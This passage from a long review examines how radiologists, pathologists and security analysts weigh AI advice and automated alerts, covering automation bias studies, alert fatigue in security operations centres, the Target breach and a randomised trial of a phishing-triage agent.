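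If the AI's output was based on the same shadow, it added no information, and the radiologist should have stayed at 30%. If it was based on something separate that the radiologist had not noticed, they should have moved to 72%. The same response is therefore too strong in the first case and too weak in the second, and the radiologist cannot tell from a bare probability which case applies.

This partly reconciles the results with those on mammograms. Wrong advice lowers the accuracy of anyone who gives advice any weight, even someone who weighs it perfectly, so low scores after wrong advice do not prove overuse. The response format also matters, because a small shift in judgement can turn a BI-RADS 3 into a 4, which counts as an error, but barely changes a probability. Radiologists also differ in whether they benefit from the AI's help, and 48% of those in Agarwal's study improved with it.

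Two more recent papers support parts of this account. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants also gave AI recommendations too little weight. They gave the recommendations more weight when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own view. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that an informative AI can make decisions worse if the person treats overlapping evidence as independent.

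Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tests this kind of division on data from 159 of the same radiologists. Its method assigns each case to the AI, the radiologist, or the radiologist with the AI's help. If the radiologists' time is free, the method scores about 0.025 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than using the best single arrangement for every case. As their time becomes more expensive, the method eventually assigns every case to the AI.

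### When half the cases are cancer

How common a disease seems to be can also change a radiologist's decisions, with or without AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a study of 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme. Half came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Screening radiologists had read all of them years earlier, mixed in with far more mammograms from healthy women. Three breast radiologists read them again for the study, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. Nobody told them that half the women had cancer.

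The table shows how often each set of readers would have recalled the women for more tests. The last column gives the threshold measure c from the first section. A lower c means the readers were readier to call something cancer.

| Readers | Cancers recalled | Healthy women not recalled | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 0.93 |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% | −0.21 |
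| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 0.63 |

The study radiologists recalled women much more readily than the original readers of the same mammograms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and unconsciously adjusted. Recalls also do no harm in an experiment, since no healthy woman has to come back for tests. Either effect could make people more willing to call images fake in experiments where half the images are fake.

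The threshold explains only part of the difference, because the study radiologists were also worse at telling cancers from healthy cases. The original readers knew about each woman's past biopsies and any symptoms she had reported. The comparison also favours the original readers because women they recalled were more likely to be diagnosed within two years.

The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With the AI's help, the radiologists moved back towards that stricter threshold. They dropped 168 of their individual positive readings and added only six. About two thirds of the dropped readings were for healthy women. After discussing the cases together, the radiologists made 71 fewer false recalls than without AI, but also found 23 fewer cancers.

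A program's threshold can thus change the radiologist's own. A detector set to flag very little may make its users less suspicious too, even of items they would have questioned without it.

### From older software to current screening

From around 2000, many radiologists in the United States used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Few women screened for breast cancer have it, so most marks were bound to be false, just as most tamper flags are false where tampering is rare.

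Computer-aided detection software did not make radiologists as accurate as its supporters had hoped. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues studied 43 US centres, some of which adopted the software (*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, 2007). At the centres that adopted it, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Any gain in cancers found was too small to distinguish from chance. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 later mammograms, read with or without the software, and found no improvement on any measure (*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, 2015).

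Current AI has done much better in a large trial. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez summarises its results:

| Result | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled (interim analysis) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
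| False positives (interim analysis) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers without a rise in false positives, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers appearing between screenings did not increase, as they should have if the extra misses that wrong advice causes in experiments had outweighed the benefits. However, the trial tested a whole screening procedure, and the fall in workload means that many mammograms no longer had two independent readings. The results do not show how much of the gain came from advice to individual radiologists, or how often they overrode the AI.

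Hospital records provide some evidence on overrides. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied an AI tool that checks CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans at eight sites of one US health system, including 62,915 from after the tool was introduced. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan up the queue and showed an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious spot. Otherwise it showed only a grey marker.

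In the hospital data, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its "no clot" results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this to mean that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the difference is weak evidence for that. About nine scans in ten have no clot, so any two competent readers will agree more often about negatives. Suppose two readers work separately, and each detects 90% of clots and correctly clears 98% of the other scans. Each will agree with about 75% of the other's positive results and 97% of the negative ones.

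Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned from later tests and patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right. They may also have checked less carefully, or worried about liability if they overruled a correct flag. The developer also improved the software's interface during these years. The records do not include an independent diagnosis for each scan, so they cannot show whether the additional flags that radiologists accepted were right.

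Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Neither years of experience nor working at night made a clear difference. Radiologists who moved the cursor over the AI's picture for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of flags, while those who did so much less or much more accepted 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists were ignoring the AI and the most engaged were checking it closely.

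This makes it hard for hospitals to supervise radiologists by counting how often they agree with the AI. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine in 2026 that she would speak to a radiologist who accepted 99 of 100 results from an AI known to be 95% accurate. That rule can catch someone who accepts nearly everything, but it requires a reliable figure for the AI's accuracy and cannot distinguish a radiologist who rejects the right 5% from one who rejects 5% at random.

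## Experiments with pathologists given AI estimates

Researchers have also given AI advice to pathologists. One of these experiments used a task that even experienced pathologists find hard to do by eye, which makes it closer to judging a tamper flag than rating a mammogram is. However, the advice was about disease, and nobody had altered the images.

### Estimating tumour cells by eye

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure when they test a tumour's DNA. If a sample has too few tumour cells, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

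The percentage refers to the number of cells, not the area they cover. Tumour cells are often much larger than the immune cells around them, so an image that looks mostly like tumour may contain mostly other cells. Counting every cell is more accurate but takes too long for routine work. Laboratories have no standard method of estimating, pathologists get little formal training in it, and their estimates for the same sample often differ widely.

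A pathologist who sees an AI estimate of 40% therefore cannot confirm it at a glance. They can still check it better than the radiologist can check the flag on the chest scan, because their own estimates carry some information. Without AI, the participants' estimates were off by about 14 percentage points on average. Participants could also switch on coloured dots that marked the cells the AI had counted as tumour, and look for mistakes. A bare tamper flag gives the radiologist nothing similar to check.

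Of the 28 participants, 25 were qualified pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with the AI's estimates. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after three quarters of that time. The researchers had trained the AI on one collection of breast cancer images. It was very accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest, many of which came from other collections.

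The table shows how far the participants' estimates were from the truth on average, in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

### How far the advice pulled the estimates

Researchers often measure the influence of advice by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

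Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. It is 0 if the pathologist ignores the advice, 1 if they adopt it, and negative if they move away from it.

Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1, and its average was 0.51. It hides disagreement, because a pathologist who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and moves down to 10% scores 0.25 instead of −0.5. The researchers also fitted a model that predicts the final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's estimate, with weights of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively.

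They interpret this as anchoring, in which a number pulls people's later judgements towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. But a sensible person also moves towards useful advice. If the pathologist's errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight for the AI is

e_own² / (e_own² + e_AI²)

where e_own and e_AI are the typical sizes of their errors. The AI deserves a weight of 0.5 if it is as accurate as the pathologist, and 0.2 if its errors are twice as large. In this experiment, the AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 assessments and further away in 234, so giving the two roughly equal weight was reasonable. To demonstrate anchoring in the strict sense, the researchers would have had to show people a number they knew to be worthless.

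The experiment also lacked a group that judged the images twice without AI. People rarely give the same estimate two weeks apart, so some of the movement towards the AI would have happened anyway. Suppose the truth is 30%, the AI says 32%, and a pathologist's first estimate is a careless 50%. On a second look, the pathologist might say 35% even while ignoring the AI, and the formula would give a weight of advice of 0.83.

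This makes an encouraging result harder to interpret. Participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and only 0.30 when it was further away. They may have recognised good advice, but the difference may also arise because the cases where the AI was closer include many unusually bad first estimates, which a second look would tend to correct with or without help.

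A weight of about one half would be a serious mistake for many tamper flags. In the theory section, a detector displayed "95% likely altered" at a hospital where 1 scan in 1,000 is altered, and the correct probability was about 2%. A radiologist who starts from 0.1% should therefore give the displayed figure a weight of about 0.02. A weight of one half would leave them about 48% confident that the scan was altered.

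### Time pressure, experience and confidence

With the countdown running, participants gave more weight to the AI's estimate (0.48, up from 0.41) and less to their own first estimate (0.50, down from 0.57). Relying more on advice makes sense for someone who has had less time to look, but it is more worrying for tamper flags, because a hurried expert also has less time to find an earlier scan or call the scanner room.

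More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up. The most experienced group would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. Lower reliance protects them from bad advice, but it also means they benefit less from good advice. Experience with tumours may not make anyone better at judging a tamper flag, since the reader studies found little link between experience and spotting fakes.

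Participants who had been confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less. Those who felt confident with the AI's help relied on it more. They rated their confidence after answering, so they may have followed the AI because they felt confident, or felt confident because their answer was close to the AI's.

### What the 7% counts

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an automation bias rate of about 7% as its main result. To calculate this rate, the researchers counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. They used 25% because one method of DNA sequencing needs at least that proportion of tumour cells.

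In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (6.8%), the AI was wrong and the participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In another 29, the AI was right and the participant switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Following the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good on this yes-or-no measure, even though participants' estimates became more accurate on average.

Because of the cut-off, a small change can count as a new error when a much larger one does not. If the truth is 30%, a participant who moves from 26% to 24% has made a new error, but if the truth is 60%, one who moves from 55% to 30% has not. Some of the 38 may also be ordinary variation between two looks at the same image.

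The countdown did not change the rate, with 19 cases in each condition. In these cases, the answers were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but errors varied so much within these small groups that chance could easily explain the difference.

The 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. The paper does not report how often the AI was on the wrong side of 25%, but each image accounts for 28 assessments, so the AI must have been wrong on at least two images to mislead participants 38 times. If it was wrong on exactly two, participants switched to its wrong answer in 68% of the assessments of those images. If it was wrong on ten, they did so in 14%. The 7% rate is therefore consistent with participants usually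 following wrong advice or usually resisting it.

In a larger experiment, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order. Their paper, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, reports enough detail to calculate several rates from the same readings. The AI was wrong on only 15 cases, so the pathologists received wrong advice in 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI.

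| What the rate counts | Share of which readings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, wrong with the AI's wrong advice (12 readings) | All readings with AI | 0.2% |
| The same 12 readings | Readings with wrong advice | 10% |
| The same 12 readings | Readings with wrong advice where the pathologist was right alone (at most 39) | At least 31% |
| Final diagnosis matched the wrong advice (93 readings) | Readings with wrong advice | 77.5% |

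Neither the top row nor the bottom row is a good summary of automation bias. The top row makes it look negligible mainly because the AI was seldom wrong, and the bottom row makes it look overwhelming mainly because the pathologists had made the same mistakes without the AI in 81 of the 93 readings.

For the same reason, the 7% does not show that pathologists resist wrong advice better than the radiologists in the mammography experiment, who gave a wrong rating in 55% to 80% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Dividing the same errors by all 40 mammograms, including those with correct advice, would give 16% to 24%. Those figures still aren't comparable with the 7%, because they include ratings that the radiologists would have got wrong without the advice.

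The trade magazine The Pathologist misread the figure in another way, writing that it "represents real patients receiving wrong answers". The 28 participants were judging images from public research collections, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

Rosbach and colleagues note that their rate agrees with a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, in which people gave up correct judgements for wrong computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases. They take this as a sign that automation bias is similar across medical settings. The agreement may be a coincidence, since each rate also depends on how often the computer was wrong, and most of the older studies did not involve images.

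They also cite a 2017 analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which found that wrong decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. This figure is easier to interpret because it covers only wrong advice. If the increase is relative, as the wording suggests, someone who is wrong 20% of the time unaided would be wrong about 25% of the time when given wrong advice.

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, by Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), measured a much larger effect. Eleven pathologists distinguished two kinds of liver cancer on 80 slides, once with AI and once without. When the AI was wrong, its advice cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter of what they were without it. A pathologist who would otherwise be right on 80% of those slides would be right on about 50%. When the AI was right, its advice raised the odds about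 fourfold. It affected both specialists and trainees.

This measures susceptibility better than the 7% does, because it compares the same slides with and without wrong advice. It also avoids the second-look problem, since the pathologists used the AI for half the slides in each session. Overall, their accuracy was 89.8% without AI and 91.4% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The AI alone was right 84.2% of the time, so the pathologists had good reason to be sceptical of it.

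Guo's pathologists had the opposite problem. They were right 83% of the time without the AI and about 92% with it, but the AI alone was right about 98% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying it. With its help, they gave a wrong diagnosis in roughly 350 readings where the AI was right and in 94 where it was wrong.

### When the AI repeats the expert's mistake

An expert's agreement with an AI can be misleading, because both may be wrong. In the lung experiment, pathologists working without help were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but in at least 68% of their readings of cases the AI got wrong. The AI's rare mistakes were therefore mostly on cases that people also find hard, where a human check is least useful.

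Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the tumour-cell data to test whether the AI reinforces an expert's own mistakes. Among estimates that were more than five points off both before and after the participant saw the AI's figure, they compared 78 cases in which the AI made a similar error with 139 in which the AI's figure differed from the participant's by more than 15 points.

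| | Similar error | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the participant's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Confidence in the final answer, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The researchers conclude that participants showed confirmation bias by giving more weight to advice that matched their own flawed judgement. The evidence for this is weak. The difference between 0.60 and 0.43 is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The selection of cases also favours the result, because the researchers required the final answer to be wrong in the same direction as the AI only in the "similar error" group. That requirement picks out cases where people ended up near the AI's mistake.

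The difference in confidence is more relevant to tamper flags. A radiologist who already distrusts a scan may feel certain that it is fake once the detector flags it, even if the same patch of noise caused both the suspicion and the flag.

Time pressure seemed to weaken the link between agreement and acceptance. A simpler explanation than reduced confirmation bias is that participants gave the AI more weight when hurried. The researchers measured how much further the final answer was from the AI's estimate as the gap between the AI's estimate and the participant's first estimate grew. Giving the AI more weight always brings the final answer closer to the AI's, so it would weaken the measured link even if confirmation bias stayed the same.

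### Missed cancers and ignored warnings

An AI can also indicate when its output is doubtful. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pathologists use this information. Eight pathologists examined 115 slides of throat tissue with and without an AI that displayed a diagnosis and labelled its confidence high or low. With the AI, they recognised 89% of the invasive cancers, up from 83%.

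The AI missed 6 of the 39 cancers and labelled its confidence as low on all six. The pathologists missed these cancers in 19 of 48 readings with AI, and in five of those 19 the pathologist had found the cancer when reading without AI. The less experienced pathologists sometimes accepted a diagnosis of healthy or nearly healthy tissue, while the specialists who were misled still recognised a serious abnormality. All the pathologists had received a written guide and a video tutorial, but these were evidently not enough to make the low-confidence label effective.

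The pathologists did better when the AI overstated the danger. It mistook three precancerous lesions for cancer, twice with high confidence, and they corrected all three. This resembles harmful reliance without harmful compliance. But the pathologists may simply have been reluctant to diagnose cancer, since in 15 other readings the AI correctly identified a cancer and the pathologist still called it precancerous.

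### From experiments to pathology departments

None of these experiments measured what happens when pathologists use AI every day. Guo and colleagues also ran their program on cases from 1,357 consecutive patients at a hospital in Guangzhou, but only to see how it would have performed. They calculated that pathologists could have skipped a second colleague's review for 69% of biopsies, because the AI classified these as cancer with high confidence and was right every time. They chose the confidence cut-off using the same patients' results, so it needs testing on new patients. Skipping the review would also remove an independent human check on the cases where the AI was most confident.

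The experiments provide no evidence about alert fatigue either. Participants reviewed a limited set of images, and the AI gave an estimate or diagnosis for each one rather than occasional alarms. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, which tested a prostate cancer program without pathologists using it, calls automation bias in this field "incompletely characterised".

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* describes a study in which pathologists regarded an AI's false alarms as useful warnings, because the marked areas deserved a closer look and a further chemical stain. The stain gave them an independent way to check those areas. An expert who has a tamper flag but no further test to order would have less reason to welcome a false alarm.

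## Security operations: interviews, alert records and a randomised trial

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks and investigates alarms, handle automated warnings all day, usually without being able to see what triggered them. Most of these alarms concern a possible intrusion rather than an altered file, so they are not strictly tamper flags. But the analyst, like the radiologist with the flagged chest scan, often can't tell whether anything is wrong with the suspicious item by looking at it.

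### From alarm to closure

Detection programs raise an alert when network traffic or activity on a computer matches a rule. Another program, the security information and event management system (SIEM), gathers these alerts and logs from across the organisation and combines them into alarms. An analyst collects evidence about an alarm and decides whether the activity was harmless. The analyst then closes the case with a short report or passes it to a senior colleague.

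*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at a large university, where two of the researchers took shifts as analysts. For example, when an alarm names an outside internet address, the analyst looks up its reputation with several outside services and searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it. The SIEM gives only that machine's temporary network address, so the analyst needs a second system to identify the device and a third to find its owner. Analysts spend most of the time on such an alarm copying values between browser tabs, and only a small part of it making the decision.

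*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs a November 2021 attack on the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. At 03:42 the attacker broke into a database server through an account that had no password, which set off no alert. At 03:44 the server began scanning outside machines. The monitoring software had raised 1,101 alerts by the time an analyst noticed and cut the server off at 07:11. About an hour later, outside services confirmed that a file the attacker had downloaded was malicious.

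The analysts inferred the break-in from what the server did afterwards. If the attacker had done nothing for a few weeks, they would have had little evidence of it. Over two decades, the most common way into the NCSA's systems was through a real user's account, often with a stolen password, and in the logs such a login can look just like one by the real user.

### What "99% false positives" means

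For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres (SOCs) and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. They were much less sure whether their tools often miss attacks; five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Analysts see false alarms every day but learn of a missed attack only if someone discovers it another way.

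The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Other estimates varied widely. One survey participant said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

Analysts in the interviews used "false positive" for two different things. The first is an alarm raised because the detector is wrong. One SOC had a customer that sold a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to insert into websites, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

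More often, the detector correctly identifies the activity, but the activity is harmless. Analysts call this a benign trigger. For example, a rule that flags outdated versions of Java will go off constantly at a company that knowingly runs old Java. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

Tamper flags can also have harmless causes. A program that checks whether files have changed will flag every authorised update, and a detector may flag a medical scan because the hospital's software compressed it. In both cases the file has changed, but nobody has attacked it. A record of authorised changes would help identify these cases, but a more sensitive detector would not, because it would find the same harmless changes.

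Analysts often resolve benign triggers with knowledge that is not in the logs. One team investigated a large data flow from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had recently bought that company. Another analyst learned that a customer's network was silent on Fridays because nobody there worked that day. An outside contractor may lack this independent signal. Some customers share few logs with the SOCs they hire, and some keep their network diagrams classified.

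Alahmadi and colleagues found that contractors tend to pass doubtful alarms on to customers, because they fear looking incompetent or facing fines if they miss something. The customer then does the work that false alarms create. Other SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close, which gives analysts a reason to close doubtful alarms rather than pass them on.

From the interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties of a useful alarm:

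- **Reliable:** it seldom goes off without good reason.
- **Explainable:** it gives the reason it went off.
- **Analytical:** it supports the analyst's own reasoning.
- **Contextual:** it includes relevant facts about the network and the business.
- **Transferable:** staff can adapt it to their own organisation.

Analysts most respected alarms that combined several sources and that they had designed themselves. They had little respect for commercial products that give a one-sentence description and keep the detection rule secret. The five properties summarise what analysts said they wanted, but the study did not test whether alarms with these properties lead to better decisions. In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference to radiologists' errors.

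### Four years of alerts

Yang and colleagues obtained 115.6 million alerts that the NCSA's network monitoring software raised between April 2018 and July 2022. They also had reports on 227 successful attacks dating back to 2002. Only 11 of those attacks fall in the period the alerts cover, so dividing 227 by 115.6 million would give a meaningless rate.

The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards by cause, but could not determine the cause of almost a quarter of them:

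| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

How many of these alerts were false depends on whether the analyst counts all attacks or only successful ones. Real attackers caused at least 27% of the alerts, but attackers who got in caused only about 1 in 13,000. As in the theory section, few flags are correct when the event they warn of is rare.

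Even 1 in 13,000 overstates how informative the alerts usually were, because the database break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts in the top row. The other 13 amount to about 1 in 1.1 million alerts. One of them was the only alert set off when someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, according to Yang and colleagues' conference slides.

From December 2020, the NCSA also had software that automatically blocked the addresses behind certain alerts. It handled 45% of alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. At one minute per alert, each member would have needed more than 25 hours a day. Analysts in this position have to ignore most individual alerts, however attentive they are.

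The automatic blocking acted on every flag of certain kinds, without human review. About 39% of those alerts were benign triggers, such as scans by outside security companies. That may be acceptable for temporarily blocking an outside address, but it would not be for shutting down a hospital's server.

Four of the 11 successful attacks set off no network alert. The true share of missed attacks could be higher, because the records include only attacks that someone eventually discovered. But the SOC had other monitoring tools whose alerts the researchers could not obtain, and those tools may have caught some of the four.

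Discovery also depended on who was at work. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. It usually discovered an attack on the day it began. In the 28 cases with usable dates, finding out what had happened then took an average of 53 days.

### How analysts cope

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on using AI to sort alerts. According to the review, overloaded analysts cope by writing suppression rules that hide every alert of a certain type, skimming the queue for the alerts marked most severe, or trusting the tool's severity score too much.

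Suppressing alerts and sorting them by severity can be reasonable habits. A suppression rule ignores every alert of one type, which is correct if alerts of that type almost never matter. The rule becomes dangerous if circumstances change or an attacker learns which alerts the security operations centre ignores. A severity score usually comes from the same tool as the alert, so an analyst who sorts by severity relies more heavily on that tool and gains no independent evidence.

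There is little evidence on how common these habits are. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of participants said they handled alerts according to severity, and 58% said they used their knowledge of normal network activity. The survey had only 20 participants and relied on self-reports.

Reducing the number of alerts can also destroy evidence. When an attacker scanned many machines, the NCSA's software combined the alerts into one summary and discarded the list of machines. Yang and colleagues could at first identify the target in only 7.5 million of the 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the SOC deletes after two years.

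Another approach is to raise fewer pointless alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research suggesting that detection rules that are not specific enough create a lot of unnecessary work. It calls machine-learning filters an "end of pipe" remedy because they deal with alerts only after bad rules have produced them.

Much of what people say about alert fatigue comes from industry reports. Ndichu and colleagues grade the studies they review and separate peer-reviewed field trials from vendor evidence. Few of their 87 core studies tested anything in a working security operations centre. The slides by Yang and colleagues cite a Forrester survey of 2,303 security staff, in which 51% felt that the volume of alerts overwhelmed their team. The survey is good evidence that staff feel overloaded, but it doesn't show that they miss more attacks as a result.

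Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. They say a SOC has alert fatigue when at least one of these passes a limit the SOC has set. The first could just mean that the SOC has too few staff, and the second that its analysts are cautious. A fall in accuracy during a shift would be better evidence of fatigue, but a SOC could measure it only if it knew which alerts were malicious. Neither Alahmadi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured this. There is therefore good evidence that analysts complain of alert fatigue, but much less evidence that it causes wrong decisions.

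### Correct decisions with poor explanations

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts from a SOC in German-speaking Europe on real alarms from that SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes for six cases. For each one, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words. They could use their normal tools but could not talk to each other.

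| Case | Truth | Correct decisions, out of 12 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled security scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Machine contacting an attacker's server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection checks | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable Wi-Fi connection | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

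The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but Moosmann and colleagues accepted only 22 of their explanations. (The table adds up to 23, a small inconsistency in the paper.)

The 83% should be compared with a baseline of 67%, which an analyst would have scored by calling every alarm false, because four of the six were. The analysts did better than that, and they recognised the true alarms in 19 of 24 decisions. But a person who knows that most alarms are harmless can often be right without understanding the case. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developers' traffic, though only one could say why it was harmless. Some of the others said it had just felt normal.

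Some analysts gave the tool's output as their reason. One justified a decision by noting that the security software had recognised the file as malicious, which would also be true of a false alarm. Like the note "alteration confirmed by radiologist" in the first section, such a report presents the tool's verdict as if it were a second opinion.

The analysts may have understood more than they wrote, since they had about five minutes per case and the researchers looked for explanations that would be useful to a colleague. One answer is also disputable. Moosmann and colleagues count the Windows connection checks as a false alarm, but a footnote lists them as a true one because the machine should never have produced that traffic.

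Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or in the SOC's database of devices. The three best performers compared these sources and searched for related events. Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted who would explain well, and one of the weakest explainers had worked in IT for more than ten years. These findings are tentative because the study covered only 12 people from one SOC. Still, the analysts had independent signals available and often did not find them in time.

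### The Target breach

The standard example of an unheeded alarm is the 2013 attack on Target, a large American retailer. Thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. Senate Commerce Committee staff compiled the main public account, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation.

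The attackers apparently got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On 30 November they installed software for moving the stolen data out, and Target's detection system, made by FireEye, raised an alert. It raised more alerts on 2 December, when they updated the software and began moving the data out. Target's antivirus software had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. Target did not act until after the Department of Justice contacted it on 12 December.

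According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's security team in Bangalore noticed an alarm and passed it to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary". Senate staff thought the team could have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised alarms often, but the staff did not know how often it did. Alert fatigue is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation of what happened at Target.

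FireEye's product could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target had switched that function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) recounts that experts told Reuters most customers did the same because false flags could interrupt email and web traffic. The article also mentions that staff at Neiman Marcus, another retailer, ignored almost 60,000 alarms during a breach because they thought the alarms were false.

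Even allowing for hindsight, Target's staff had an unusually good clue, because two different products had flagged the same server. Suppose each product's flag multiplied the odds of an attack by 18, like the detector's in the theory section, and the two products made their mistakes independently. If the odds of an attack were 1 to 999 beforehand, one flag would raise them to about 1 to 55, and both together would raise them to about 1 to 3, which is more than enough to justify looking at the server. It is unclear from the public account whether anyone at Target put the two warnings together.

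### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

The best experimental evidence on security analysts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested a Microsoft product, an AI agent that judges whether emails reported by employees are malicious. Phishing emails are often forged to look like a real company's, so the agent's verdicts are closer to tamper flags than most security alarms are. But the analysts could check these verdicts by examining the email's text, links and attachments.

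In the trial, Bono randomly assigned 167 analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups. The control group saw emails in random order with no AI. A second group saw the emails the agent had labelled malicious before the others, but did not know that an AI had sorted them. The third group saw the emails in the same order, with the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono told this group that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

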